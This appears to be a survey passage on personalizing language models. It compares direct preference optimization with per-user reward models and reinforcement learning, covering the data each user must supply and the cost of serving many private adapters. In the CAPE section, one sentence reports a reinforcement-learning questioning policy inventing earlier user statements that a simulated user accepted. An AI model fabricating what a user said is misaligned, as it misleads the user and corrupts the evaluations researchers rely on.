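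*Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2026) represents the user as text. One model learns to summarize a user's preferences and past conversations, and a reward model that takes the summary as input is trained alongside it. The summaries can go straight into another model's prompt, so the reward model is needed only during training. Answers written with these summaries won 72% of comparisons with GPT-4o's default answers. POPI is similar but evaluates its summaries with a DPO loss.

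### When both routes lead to the same policy

With unlimited data, the two methods produce the same policy, q from the DPO derivation, if people choose as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts and both models are flexible enough.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that direct preference optimization and reward modeling followed by reinforcement learning have the same solution for any set of preference pairs, even a finite one. This holds if the reward model can express exactly the same rewards as the policy can express implicitly. With a KL penalty, the proof also requires that the policy can represent the best solution.

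Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out what happens with unlimited data when one of the models is too limited:

| | Policy can represent the best answers | Policy can't |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model can represent the true reward | Same result | Reward-based is at least as good |
| Reward model can't | Direct is at least as good | Either can win |

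Small experiments with GPT-2 Large, which limited the policy or the reward model by freezing parts of it, confirmed the pattern.

Personalization methods often use few parameters to represent each user. P-DPO gives the policy ten vectors per user, and PReF gives the reward model a handful of weights. If a user's preferences are easy to score but hard to write for, P-DPO's small set of vectors will limit it, and the reward-based method should do better. If PReF's shared scores don't capture the user's preferences, reinforcement learning can't recover them, but a direct method with enough data might still learn them.

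*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) had earlier shown, for linear rewards and similarly simple policies, that which route has the smaller error depends on the sizes of the two models. With n preference pairs, a reward model with d_R weights and a policy with d_P weights, the error scales as √(d_R/n) for the reward-based route and as d_P/(βn) for DPO. Setting β to √(d_P/n) makes DPO's error scale as √(d_P/n), so the route with fewer weights to learn has the advantage. The paper also found that if the linear model can't express the reward, the reward-based route has a permanent error, while DPO can reduce its error by adjusting β.

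Early experiments comparing DPO with PPO gave conflicting results, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the quality of the reward models. DPO outperformed PPO in Rafailov and colleagues' 2023 experiments, where PPO relied on a small reward model trained for three passes over the data. PPO did better in later comparisons that gave it a strong reward model or a perfect reward signal.

### Why reward models often win in practice

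Swamy and colleagues ran the cleanest population-level test. They trained two groups of models to summarize Reddit posts, starting from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and using the same human choices. They trained the first group on the choices with ordinary DPO. For the second, they fitted a reward model to the choices, had the policy write 25 summaries of each post, and ran DPO on the highest- and lowest-scoring summaries as the preference pair. Both groups had the same loss, number of steps and other training settings.

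The models trained on newly scored summaries won more often, with GPT-4o as the judge. The procedure also improved a model that had already finished ordinary DPO training, without any new human choices. This is surprising because the reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the choices it learned from.

Swamy and colleagues tested several possible explanations. Adding nearly three times as many prompts to the scoring step hardly helped, so the benefit doesn't come simply from more training text. The procedure still improved a DPO-trained model when all the original pairs came from a single policy, so it doesn't depend on reward models making better use of varied data. The remaining explanation is that recognizing a good summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model could learn the simpler task from fewer examples, and reinforcement learning would then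 only have to search among policies that are best for some simple reward. In support, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries nearly as well as one as large as the policy.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* casts doubt on one form of this explanation, in which implicit rewards rank answers badly because the policy must also learn to write them. In one test, models had to find a route that visits every point in a network once and returns to the start. The policy never wrote a correct route, yet its implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model. A policy can therefore rank answers well without being able to write them, though this one would be useless to a user who wants answers.

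The paper's explanation is that implicit rewards depend too much on exact wording. An explicit reward model scores an answer from the network's internal representation of the whole text, which is similar for answers with similar meanings. An implicit reward is computed from the probabilities of the answer's specific tokens. The probabilities of all possible tokens at each position must sum to one, so training that makes one phrase more likely can make another with the same meaning less likely.

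To test this, the researchers trained models to prefer four handwritten answers that agree with a statement over four that disagree. Both kinds of reward ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases of them, the explicit reward was still right every time, while the implicit reward was right only 2% of the time, far below chance. Training on only eight fixed answers is an extreme case, but in a more realistic test with six models and ordinary chat data, explicit rewards were still more robust to paraphrase and translation, and more accurate on new pairs similar to the training data. When the subject changed, such as from chat to mathematics, implicit rewards did as well or better.

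If a user has judged only a dozen pairs, personal DPO may teach the policy the phrases in the answers she chose instead of the quality she liked in them. A reward model is more likely to recognize that quality in answers that are worded differently.

Shi and colleagues also argue that a reward model can need fewer samples than DPO. A policy writes one token at a time, so it must learn how good each unfinished answer is likely to become, which depends on both the user's reward and the reference model's own tendencies. A reward model only has to score the finished answer. Suppose answers have d = 1,000 features and users care about k = 10 of them. With n samples, the reward model's error can then shrink in proportion to k·log(d)/n, or about 69/n, while DPO's shrinks in proportion to d/n, or 1,000/n.

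The proof covers only two-token answers, and its lower bound for DPO applies only once n exceeds roughly d², which is a million pairs in this example and more than any single user supplies. The reward model's faster rate assumes a search for the best small set of features, which is rarely feasible. A practical method has a proven error of about √(k·log(d)/n), which is no better than DPO's in this range.

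Their experiment is more relevant to personalization than the proof. They trained both kinds of reward on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs labeled for quality or for safety, starting from the same model. The explicit reward model did better than the other as the number of pairs fell. Even 1,000 pairs is far more than most people would provide, and the labels did not represent any one person's taste. Still, the trend favors reward models for the small number of pairs an individual user would provide.

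### Reward models for individual users

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, compared eight ways of predicting users' choices, most of them reward models built on Llama 2 7B. They used three datasets:

| Data | Samples | Users | Samples on which any user disagrees | How often the majority's choice matches each user's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalized Soups | 53,000 | 6 simulated | 100% | 51–59% |
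| TL;DR | 179,000 | 5 real annotators | 49% | 81–87% |
| Personal-LLM | 333,000 | 8 simulated | 87% | 33–93% |

The choice of method mattered more when users disagreed more. Where they disagreed strongly, accuracy varied by up to 36% between methods. On TL;DR, almost all the methods did about equally well, as Barreto and colleagues' theory would suggest. The exception was retrieval, which puts the user's three most relevant past choices in a language model's prompt. It scored close to chance on all three datasets. Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness in reward models that read a user's pairs in the prompt, since reversing the labels rarely changed their predictions.

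The reward-model version of P-DPO, which uses the same user vectors and two-part loss, was the most accurate method throughout, beating a separate reward model for each user by up to 6%. The averages hide poorer results for one minority user in Personal-LLM, whose choices matched the majority's only 33% of the time. A pooled reward model did poorly for this user, a separate one did well, and the version with shared components was in between. For new users with 30 to 300 pairs, a method that meta-learns from many users' examples came close to separate reward models trained on the full data.

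The data may favor reward models in general, because the eight simulated users of Personal-LLM are themselves reward models. Each one gives every answer a fixed score and never contradicts itself, which is less true of real people. The number of choices per user is also unrealistically high, with thousands for each of only five to eight users.

Dong and colleagues also measured what they call the personalization tax. They took a reward model that could already identify safe and well-reasoned answers and fine-tuned a copy for each user. On TL;DR, these abilities hardly changed. On the other two datasets, the copies predicted users' choices much better but became up to 20% worse at picking safe and correct answers.

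That figure describes the reward models, because Dong and colleagues did not train any policies. A policy trained on such a reward could lose less safety, since the KL penalty holds it near a reference model that is still safe. It could also lose more, if reinforcement learning pushes it toward the unsafe answers that the reward model now overrates. Direct methods have side effects too, as one DITTO adapter did on programming problems. No study in either literature has measured both routes' side effects in the same test. Developers of a reward-based system could add a general safety score to the personal one before training the policy, whereas with a direct method they would have to mix general safety pairs into each user's data.

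Larger reward models don't solve the problem of personal taste by themselves. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested general reward models on pairs of answers where the better one depends on the user. Across three domains, the 20-billion-parameter version of InternLM2 ranked 63% to 67% of pairs correctly, while the 7-billion-parameter version ranked 66% to 75%. Both did better than chance because personal preferences overlap with general quality, but they were far below the near-perfect accuracy of the benchmark's oracle.

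### The closest head-to-head comparison: Personalized GRPO

Few studies compare the text that the two routes write for the same users. One that comes close is by Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*. Their method, P-GRPO, modifies a popular reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and converts each reward R into an advantage:

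advantage = (R − mean of the sampled rewards) / (their standard deviation)

Answers with positive advantages become more likely and the others less likely. To compute the advantages, P-GRPO replaces the mean and standard deviation with a running mean and standard deviation of the rewards for all past answers to users in the same preference group.

Suppose four answers for a user earn rewards of 0.3, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5, and her group's rewards have averaged 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. GRPO gives the answers advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. P-GRPO gives them 0, 1, 1 and 2, because all four rewards are at or above the group's average.

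The paper's argument that GRPO's version favors the majority's preferences is only partly convincing. All the sampled answers are for the same prompt and the same user preference, so GRPO never compares one group's rewards with another's at this step. In the example, P-GRPO's advantages are GRPO's multiplied by 0.7, plus 1. Adding the same amount to every answer's advantage changes the noise in training much more than its average direction. The main difference is that GRPO gives every prompt about the same weight, while P-GRPO gives more weight to prompts where the answers' rewards differ widely by the group's standards.

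The comparison also includes GDPO, which conditions a DPO loss on the same groups. The table shows word overlap (ROUGE-1) with a reference text in three tasks: writing reviews by invented music fans, writing book reviews, and describing the music a user would probably play next.

| Task | Model | Group DPO | GRPO | P-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented music reviews | Qwen3 8B | 0.566 | 0.608 | 0.627 |
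| Invented music reviews | Gemma 2B | 0.530 | 0.604 | 0.613 |
| Book reviews | Qwen3 8B | 0.499 | 0.608 | 0.614 |
| Book reviews | Gemma 2B | 0.401 | 0.553 | 0.553 |
| Music descriptions | Qwen3 8B | 0.385 | 0.434 | 0.465 |
| Music descriptions | Gemma 2B | 0.251 | 0.560 | 0.562 |

Reinforcement learning scored higher than DPO in every row of the table, and in most rows the gap was much larger than P-GRPO's improvement over GRPO. But its reward was word overlap with the reference text, the same kind of score that the table reports, whereas DPO's training did not use that score. On music descriptions with Qwen3 8B, DPO's answers were closer in meaning to the references (0.318, compared with 0.291 for both forms of reinforcement learning), which suggests that reinforcement learning's advantage was partly specific to matching words.

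The study computes rewards directly from the reference texts, so it has no reward model fitted to people's choices. Its groups also don't correspond to individual people. For book reviews, each group is a star rating, so one reader's two-star and five-star reviews belong to different groups. The results show that reinforcement learning on a known target can beat DPO, but not whether reinforcement learning on a learned personal reward can.

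In Singh and colleagues' simulated test, by contrast, FSPO did better than VPL, but the two methods also represent the user differently. The gains from FedPDPO's private reward head suggest that combining the two approaches might help, although its clients did not use the head for reinforcement learning.

### The experiment that is missing

No published study appears to compare direct preference optimization with per-user reward models followed by reinforcement learning while holding the users, their choices and the base model fixed. Li and colleagues' design would make such a test fairly easy, because the same user vectors can be prepended to the input of either a policy or a reward model.

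It would need at least four versions of the language model, all trained on the same preference pairs from real people:

| | No user information | With user vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Ordinary DPO | P-DPO |
| Reward-based | Pooled reward model, then reinforcement learning | Personal reward model, then reinforcement learning |

The versions without user information matter because Swamy and colleagues' results suggest that the reward-based route would do better even without that information. The important measure is therefore how much each route gains from adding the user vectors. Best-of-N sampling with the personal reward model would be a useful fifth version. It would take little compute and would show whether a poor result came from the reward model's scores or from the reinforcement learning.

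The policies should also end up at a similar KL divergence from the reference model. Otherwise one route might score higher only because its β let its policy move further from that model. Each route should get the same amount of tuning, since Swamy and colleagues' well-tuned DPO scored much higher than DPO had in earlier work.

The people who supplied the preference pairs should judge the new answers without knowing which model wrote them. Answer length should be recorded so that the analysis can separate its effect from personal taste. Results for each person matter as well as averages, as the minority user in Personal-LLM shows. Safety and reasoning tests should be run on the finished policies because of the personalization tax.

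The two routes are hard to compare mainly because the effects are small. In PRISM-X, participants preferred P-DPO to ordinary DPO about 53% of the time. Detecting an effect that small with 80% probability takes roughly 2,200 independent comparisons. Detecting a three-point difference between the gains of the two routes would take about four times as many. Researchers would need still more if each person judged several answers, because one person's judgments tend to be similar.

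## How much data each user must supply

When researchers say that a method personalizes a model from ten responses, they count only the responses of the person it serves. Most such methods also train beforehand on other people's choices, real or simulated, which can number in the hundreds of thousands. The table lists the two amounts separately.

| System and test | From the user it serves | From other users, beforehand |
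|---|---|---|
| P-DPO, summaries (TL;DR) | About 2,330 choices on average | The rest of 23,299 choices by ten workers with simulated preferences |
| P-DPO, conversations (PRISM) | At least four choices on average | The rest of 6,431 choices, from a pool of about 1,500 people |
| DITTO | Seven texts (four in the user study) | None |
| FSPO, Roleplay | Up to eight labeled pairs (nine in the human study) | About 362,000 invented preferences, out of 1.38 million across all domains |
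| PReF | Ten choices in simulations, 15 in the human test | Up to 8,400 choices by 84 simulated users |
| LINEUP | One past record or more, to which training fits eight numbers | The histories of many other users |

P-DPO probably needed far less data per user on TL;DR than it was given. When Li and colleagues increased the number of workers from ten to 40, the 30 added workers supplied only about 490 choices each, and accuracy on workers seen in training stayed above 90%. However, these workers were simulated and had perfectly consistent preferences, and real preferences are harder to learn.

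DITTO is the only system that uses no data from other users, but it starts from a model already trained to follow instructions. Shaikh and colleagues also used the author's texts to prompt or fine-tune a version of Mistral without that training, and it won only about 10% of comparisons with DITTO.

PReF also requires several people to judge the same pair of answers. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so they didn't judge the same pairs. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had language models play the participants and supply the missing judgments, 50 for each prompt.

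### How much information a choice carries

A choice between two answers gives at most one bit of information, so N choices can distinguish at most 2^N kinds of user (256 for FSPO's eight pairs). *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) compares the task to the game of Twenty Questions, in which each answer rules out some possible preferences. Twenty answers could distinguish at most about a million kinds of user.

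Real choices are noisy. Suppose half of users pick the longer answer 75% of the time and the other half pick it 25% of the time. A single choice then gives only 0.19 bits of information about which group a user belongs to. Eight choices give at most 1.5 bits, enough to distinguish about three kinds of user, instead of the 256 that eight noiseless choices could distinguish.

A few choices give only a rough estimate of how often a user prefers the longer answer. If the true rate is p, an estimate from n choices has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a rate near one half and eight choices, that is about 0.18. A user with no preference has a 14% chance of picking the longer answer at least six times out of eight, so that result is weak evidence of a preference. Getting the standard error down to 0.05 takes 100 choices.

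More data can't make a user's choices more consistent, either. In one test in *VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026), simulated people choose between meals according to two tastes, with some randomness. Even a method that knew each person's tastes exactly could predict only 66% of their choices.

### When other people's choices help

Suppose people in general prefer the longer of two answers 60% of the time, but Ana's true rate is 50% and Ben's is 10%. A system that assumes 60% for everyone is off by 10 points for Ana and 50 for Ben. An estimate from eight of the user's own choices would typically be off by 18 points for Ana and 11 for Ben. With only eight choices from each user, the general rate is therefore usually the better estimate for Ana but not for Ben.

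A system doesn't know the true rates, so it has to blend the two sources. The usual weight on the user's own choices is

w = τ² / (τ² + 0.25/n)

where τ is the standard deviation of true rates across users and 0.25/n is the squared standard error of n choices by someone near one half. If τ is 0.1, eight choices get a weight of 0.24. Suppose Ben picks the longer answer once in eight tries. The blended estimate is 0.24 × 0.125 + 0.76 × 0.6, or about 0.49, so the system concludes that a man who nearly always wants the shorter answer has no preference. If τ is 0.3, the weight rises to 0.74 and the estimate falls to 0.25, which is much closer.

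The user's own choices outweigh everyone else's once their number, n, exceeds 0.25/τ². This threshold is 25 choices when τ is 0.1 and about three when τ is 0.3. Sui and colleagues derive a condition of the same form for fitting LINEUP's eight numbers. With few examples, the guess learned from other users works better unless the individual is far from it.

Other people's data can also show how tastes vary, which is more informative than the average alone. Suppose a system has learned that 62.5% of people pick the longer answer nine times out of ten and the other 37.5% pick it one time in ten. The average is still 60%, but if Ben picks the shorter answer once, he is 84% likely to belong to the second group. A second such choice raises that to 98%.

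FSPO, PReF and LINEUP all borrow patterns of this sort, while P-DPO gives a new user only the average. Such patterns can fit some people badly. For example, a system that sorts users into those who want long answers and those who want short ones would misclassify someone who wants long answers about work and short ones about everything else.

### Learning curves

Singh and colleagues varied how many labeled pairs FSPO takes as input and how much data it trains on. The figures are win rates against the released model on Roleplay for users not seen in training.

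| Labeled pairs from the user | Win rate | Share of training data used | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.7% | 10% | 70.1% |
| 2 | 69.3% | 25% | 69.5% |
| 4 | 72.1% | 50% | 78.3% |
| 8 | 82.6% | 100% | 82.6% |

Pooled IPO, which uses no information about the user, scored 72.4% on the same test. FSPO only matched it with four pairs, so its whole advantage appeared between four and eight pairs. This is odd because additional examples usually help less and less. In the Reviews domain, going from four pairs to eight raised FSPO's win rate by only two points, from 78.4% to 80.4%. Without a result for 16 pairs, it is hard to say whether eight is a threshold or one of the measurements is off.

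Singh and colleagues describe both curves as rising steadily, but the second dips slightly between 10% and 25% of the data. The dip is small enough to be noise. Still, two and a half times as much data brought no improvement there, while the next doubling added almost nine points. Near the top of both curves, halving the user's own pairs lowered the score by 10.5 points, compared with 4.3 points for halving the training data.

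Shenfeld and colleagues simulate users with two assigned traits each and compare three reward-based methods as each user answers more questions. One of these methods, PAL, places each user at a point in a learned space and scores answers by how close they are to that point.

| Method | 5 answers | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 77% | 83% | 85% |
| VPL | 78% | 80% | 80% |
| PAL | 56% | 59% | 61% |

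VPL stops improving after ten answers. Shenfeld and colleagues think its encoder, which reads the user's pairs, has trouble using many of them, while PReF's weights can always be refitted. A separate reward model for each user needed about 25 times as many answers as PReF to do equally well, because it learns nothing from other users. PReF needs more answers per user when it uses more shared scores, since each score adds a weight to estimate. With 40 answers per user, using more than six scores improved results only slightly.

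DITTO gains most from the first few texts a user supplies. Shaikh and colleagues measured its win rate for each author relative to its win rate with one text. The rate was 5% higher with two texts, 11.9% higher with three, and 15.4% higher with seven. These gains are relative, so a method that won 60% of comparisons with one text would win about 67% with three and 69% with seven.

More computing can replace some of the data a user would otherwise supply. DITTO's win rate rose by 21% when the model wrote ten rejected answers per prompt instead of two, a larger gain than the six extra texts gave. Adding texts to the prompt of a model that hadn't been fine-tuned didn't improve its results.

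LINEUP's accuracy on news categories rose only slightly with a longer history. Macro-F1, a measure that gives rare categories as much weight as common ones, rose more, from 0.560 with one past record to 0.621 with the full history. So a longer history seems to help mainly with rare categories, where the population's habits are a poor guide. A private adapter trained on the full history had a macro-F1 of 0.556, slightly below LINEUP's with a single record.

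### Demonstrations against pairwise labels

Seven texts can carry more information than 500 clicks, because each click carries at most one bit. Shaikh and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback using data from one of the paper's authors, not from the 16 participants in their user study. This author wrote four demonstrations and labeled 500 pairs of answers from Mistral 7B. The team then trained one model with DITTO on the demonstrations and others with ordinary DPO on up to 500 of the labels.

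Even all 500 preference labels on Mistral's own answers brought no improvement relative to DITTO. Neither answer in a pair sounded like the person, so choosing between them gave little information about how the person would write. After Mistral was fine-tuned on the demonstrations, its answers were closer to the person's writing and the labels helped, but 500 were still too few to match DITTO. This method also used the demonstrations, so the labels did not replace them.

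The result comes from one person's writing and 20 comparisons per model, so a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 points. The labeler also had the demonstrations in mind as the ideal, which favors the method that trains on them. The direction of the result is still plausible because the gap in effort is so wide. At 20 seconds a pair, 500 labels take nearly three hours.

Demonstrations also take effort to write. Participants in the user study started from a GPT-4 draft and typically changed a lot of it, with an average edit distance of 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1. They could do this because they knew what their own emails should look like. Someone asking for a travel plan or an explanation of a disease can't write the ideal answer, so for those requests it is more practical to give feedback by choosing between responses.

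A user can also describe what she wants. PRISM's participants had each written instructions for an AI model, and Shenfeld and colleagues put those instructions in the prompt. The answers won 61.9% of simulated comparisons with unpersonalized ones, while PReF won 76.7% after five choices and 80.2% after ten. Some of PReF's lead probably doesn't come from personalization, because a pooled reward model that scored about 10 points below PReF would still be 5 to 8 points ahead of the written instructions.

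### Choosing what to ask

The value of a choice depends on the question. PReF keeps a matrix H that records how much it has learned about each of a user's weights:

H = βI + Σ p(1 − p) · d dᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, β is a small starting value, d is the difference between two answers' shared scores, and p is the predicted chance that the user picks the first answer. The sum runs over the questions the user has answered. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, so the system learns most from a question when it can't predict the answer. The next pair should be the one with the largest √(dᵀH⁻¹d), which measures the system's remaining uncertainty about that pair.

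Suppose there are two scores, detail and formality, and β is 0.5. A user has answered three questions about pairs that differed by 1 in detail and not at all in formality, each with p near one half. Each question adds 0.25 to the detail entry of H, so the three together raise it from 0.5 to 1.25, and the formality entry stays at 0.5. The uncertainty is √(1/1.25), or 0.89, for another detail question and √(1/0.5), or 1.41, for a formality question, so PReF picks a formality question next. It then steers a language model to write two responses that differ in formality. With questions chosen this way, PReF needed 15 answers to reach the accuracy that took more than 40 with random questions.

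*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li et al., 2026) presents CAPE, a system that asks users directly about their preferences instead of showing them pairs of answers. For each task, CAPE can ask about up to 15 preferences, such as the level of detail or the use of analogies, and a typical user cares about two to four of them. If a user cares about three of the 15, five random questions will cover one of them on average and will miss all three for about a quarter of such users. CAPE avoids this problem by learning from other people's complete profiles which preferences go together. For example, someone who wants detail often wants worked examples too, so one answer also updates the system's estimates of preferences it hasn't asked about.

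In tests with simulated users on medical, mathematical, commonsense and social problems, CAPE's answers matched the users' preferences 80.8% of the time. A questioning policy trained by reinforcement learning reached 68.5% and needed 2.5 to more than 15 times as many interactions. There are 360,360 ways to ask five of 15 questions in order, and reinforcement learning gets feedback only after the last question. CAPE's predictor has about 12,000 parameters, while the reinforcement learning policy has 8 billion. Most of CAPE's gain came from the learned correlations, and choosing questions adaptively shortened each conversation by about one question.

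CAPE shifts the burden of supplying data from the user to other people, because everyone in its training data must have a complete profile. Complete profiles are easy to get from simulated users, but simulated users can be too agreeable. When Bose and colleagues let them elaborate on their answers, the reinforcement learning policy invented earlier statements by the user, and the simulator accepted them.

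VISTA uses a shared encoder to turn a person's survey answers into 32 numbers, and a second network to turn those into a steering vector for a frozen Llama 3 8B. Xu and colleagues trained it on the World Values Survey, using 3,956 people in the US and Britain who had each answered about 130 questions on subjects such as religion, politics and science.

VISTA selects the questions that would best predict the person's answers to the questions the system will need later. Ordinary adaptive tests, such as some exams, instead select the questions that best measure the test-taker's hidden trait, but a question can reveal a lot about somebody without bearing on the task at hand. VISTA stops when the best remaining question would add less than a set fraction of what the first one was expected to add.

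On average, that happened after 6% of the questionnaire, which is about eight questions if the base is the 130 that a respondent answered, or 14 if it is all 226 in the survey. VISTA still kept 94% of the gain it got from a full set of answers, while standard adaptive testing kept at most 42%. The full gain is modest, however, since even with all the answers the encoder predicted a person's remaining choices only 8.7 points better than it did from somebody else's answers. These results are also for survey answers, and they don't measure how well the same few questions would predict which chatbot reply someone prefers.

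Each question also takes the user some effort to answer. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) models an assistant that asks about some of a user's preferences and guesses the others, and weighs the number of questions against how closely the result matches what the user wanted. If 90% of people want the same thing, asking raises the chance of getting it right from 90% to 100%. If people are split evenly, asking raises it from 50% to 100%, so the questions worth asking are those that divide people. Asking badly can give a worse result than not asking. On the benchmark that Bose and colleagues used, 29% of frontier models' attempts to draw out a user's preferences led to answers that suited the user less than a generic reply.

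### New users and changing tastes

P-DPO's personal vectors don't help with unseen users, even after training on more people. Trained on 40 workers instead of ten, it ranked unseen workers' pairs about as well as ordinary DPO did (57.9% against 57.6%). By contrast, FSPO and PReF can use a new user's first choice, and LINEUP can use their first record.

Even a long record of a user's preferences in one subject may be of little use in another. Bose and colleagues point out that the same person may want rigorous derivations in mathematics and intuitive explanations in biology. The texts users give DITTO have the same limitation, since a few emails mostly show how someone writes emails.

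There is much less evidence about tastes that change over time. Most PRISM-X participants said their stated preferences hadn't changed in two years, but people may not notice small changes in what they like. The experiments in the table fit each user only once, so they can't show how a method performs when a user's tastes change.

When a user's taste changes, a system that weighs all her choices equally can need many new ones to catch up. Suppose she has made 200 choices and picked the shorter answer in 80% of them, and then her taste reverses, so that she picks the longer answer 80% of the time. After 100 more choices, 180 of the 300 still favor short answers, and the system still predicts that she prefers them. It needs 200 new choices to reach an even split. A system that reads only her latest eight choices needs eight new ones to replace the old, and there is a 94% chance that most of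 those eight favor the longer answer. However, its estimate always has the large error of a small sample. A learned vector or a private adapter fitted to the whole record behaves like the first system, unless the developer gives recent choices more weight, and an FSPO prompt filled with the latest pairs behaves like the second.

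## The cost of storing, serving and maintaining many personal policies

A developer who fits a policy to each user has to store all the policies, apply the right one whenever a user writes, rebuild them all when the underlying language model changes, and check that each one is safe. Of these tasks, storage takes the fewest resources.

### What a million users take up

The table gives the space each method needs with a model the size of Llama 2 7B, at two bytes per number and four bytes per token of text.

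| What the system keeps for each user | One user | A million users |
|---|---|---|
| A full copy of the model | 14 GB | 14,000 TB |
| A private adapter (OPPU) | 8.4 MB | 8.4 TB |
| PerFit's private shifts | 1.6 MB | 1.6 TB |
| Ten P-DPO vectors | 82 KB | 82 GB |
| Eight labeled pairs for FSPO, about 3,000 tokens | 12 KB | 12 GB |
| A POPI summary, about 200 tokens | 0.8 KB | 0.8 GB |
| P-DPO's weights on 100 clusters | 200 bytes | 200 MB |
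| LINEUP's code | 16 bytes | 16 MB |

LINEUP and Profile-to-PEFT need little storage per user because nearly everything they learn is in parts that all users share. Sui and colleagues count 151 MB of shared parts for LINEUP, so it takes up more space than private adapters until there are 17 users. At 1,024 users, it needs 0.15 GB, compared with 8.6 GB for private adapters. Profile-to-PEFT generates an adapter for each query and then discards it, so it stores no weights per user, but its shared network takes up 615 MB.

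The table leaves out the user's history, which both LINEUP and Profile-to-PEFT have to read. A history of 50,000 words takes about 300 KB, so for every method below PerFit in the table, the raw records would need more space than the personal part.

Even 8.4 TB of private adapters fits on one large hard disk, but bigger models have bigger adapters. *Serving Heterogeneous LoRA Adapters in Distributed LLM Inference Systems* (Jaiswal, Arun et al., 2025) puts a typical adapter at about 1% of its model's size. For a model with 200 billion weights at one byte each, that is 2 GB per adapter, or 2,000 TB for a million users. OPPU's adapters are only 0.06% of their model's size.

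Fast memory is the main constraint. Llama 2 7B occupies 14 GB, which leaves room on an 80 GB GPU for about 7,900 of OPPU's adapters if the GPU holds nothing else. The largest server used in *S-LoRA* (Sheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) had 670 GB of main memory, enough for about 80,000 adapters.

### Serving many adapters from one model

GPUs are efficient when they multiply one weight matrix W by inputs from many users at once, which is called batching. Merging an adapter into the model by replacing W with W + BA adds no work per token, but the merged matrix suits only one user. Everyone else has to wait for a swap or use a separate copy of the model. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, a 2026 review, notes that the shared matrix batches cleanly but users' own adapters can't be applied in the same multiplication.

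S-LoRA computes the base model's product Wv for the whole batch in one operation, then adds the adapter term BAv separately for each user. At rank 8, the second step takes only 0.4% as many multiplications as the first. S-LoRA stores the adapters in the server's main memory and copies to the GPU only those that the current batch needs. While that batch runs, it checks the waiting queue and fetches the adapters for the next one.

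Sheng and colleagues compared this with two simpler designs, using Llama 7B and rank-8 adapters on one GPU, and measured how many requests each completed per second.

| Adapters available | S-LoRA | A merged copy of the model for each adapter | Swapping adapters between batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.05 | 2.04 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 7.99 | Out of memory | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 7.64 | Out of memory | Not tested |
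| 2,000 | 7.61 | Out of memory | Not tested |

S-LoRA's throughput fell by only 5% when the number of adapters rose from five to 2,000. The batch size limits how many adapters are active at once, so the extra ones mostly stay unused in main memory. The simulated traffic also favored a few popular adapters, which helps throughput.

Punica has a GPU routine that applies many different adapters in one operation, and vLLM, a widely used serving program, now has routines derived from it. These routines still slow down as the requests in a batch use more adapters. *LoRazor* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of vLLM with batches of 256 requests. When the number of different adapters rose from 8 to 128, the time to produce one more token for every request rose from 21.9 to 48.8 milliseconds with a 3-billion-weight model, and from 35.7 to 80.0 with a 7-billion-weight one. For a user of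 the smaller model, that is a drop from about 46 tokens a second to 20.

Much of the delay comes from unnecessary scheduling. vLLM divides the batch into tiles of 16 rows and, for every adapter, starts GPU work on all 16 tiles. An adapter with two requests needs only one tile, so the other 15 blocks of work start and stop without computing anything. LoRazor starts only the work that each adapter's requests need. This change alone raised throughput by a factor of 2.3 to 2.4 at 128 adapters, without altering any useful computation.

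LoRazor can also stop applying an adapter partway through an answer and let the base model finish. With both changes, throughput was 2.6 and 3.0 times vLLM's on the two models, and accuracy fell by a relative 2.9% on average. Li and colleagues tested arithmetic, database queries, medicine and science, but not writing style. Stopping early is riskier for a style adapter, because the second half of an email could drift back to the base model's voice.

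Other systems focus on getting adapters to the GPU. As Jaiswal and colleagues describe them, Toppings uses the CPU to compute an adapter's effect on the prompt while the adapter is still loading, Chameleon caches adapters in GPU memory, and dLoRA merges an adapter into the model when that is worthwhile. Their own system, LoRAServe, groups adapters of similar rank on the same server. When a rank-8 adapter shared a server with a rank-128 one, the slowest 5% of its requests waited at least 84% longer for a first token than they would have beside other rank-8 adapters. A personal service can avoid this delay by giving every user an adapter of the same rank.

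Evenly spread traffic remains a problem for serving personal adapters. Jaiswal and colleagues studied a week of requests in October 2025 at a company with more than a thousand adapters. The five most popular took over 70% of the traffic, so the company could merge each of them into its own copy of the model. Traffic to private adapters isn't concentrated in this way. A million users who each send ten requests a day produce about 116 requests a second, and nearly every request in a batch needs a different adapter. LoRazor's most varied test still had two requests per adapter, and all 128 adapters were copies of the same four.

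Mind Lab's *MinT* (2026) is the largest attempt so far. Its catalog holds a million adapters for a shared base model, with small working sets in main memory and on the GPU and the rest in shared storage. The serving tests used only a selection of these adapters. Loading an adapter for the first time could slow down users whose adapters were already active. For mixture-of-experts models, which divide each layer into many specialized parts, the delay depended more on the number of separate pieces in an adapter than on its total size. Packing the pieces together made loading more than eight times faster. *MinT* also loads each new adapter in the background before making it available, so a user's latest update arrives a little late but doesn't delay replies.

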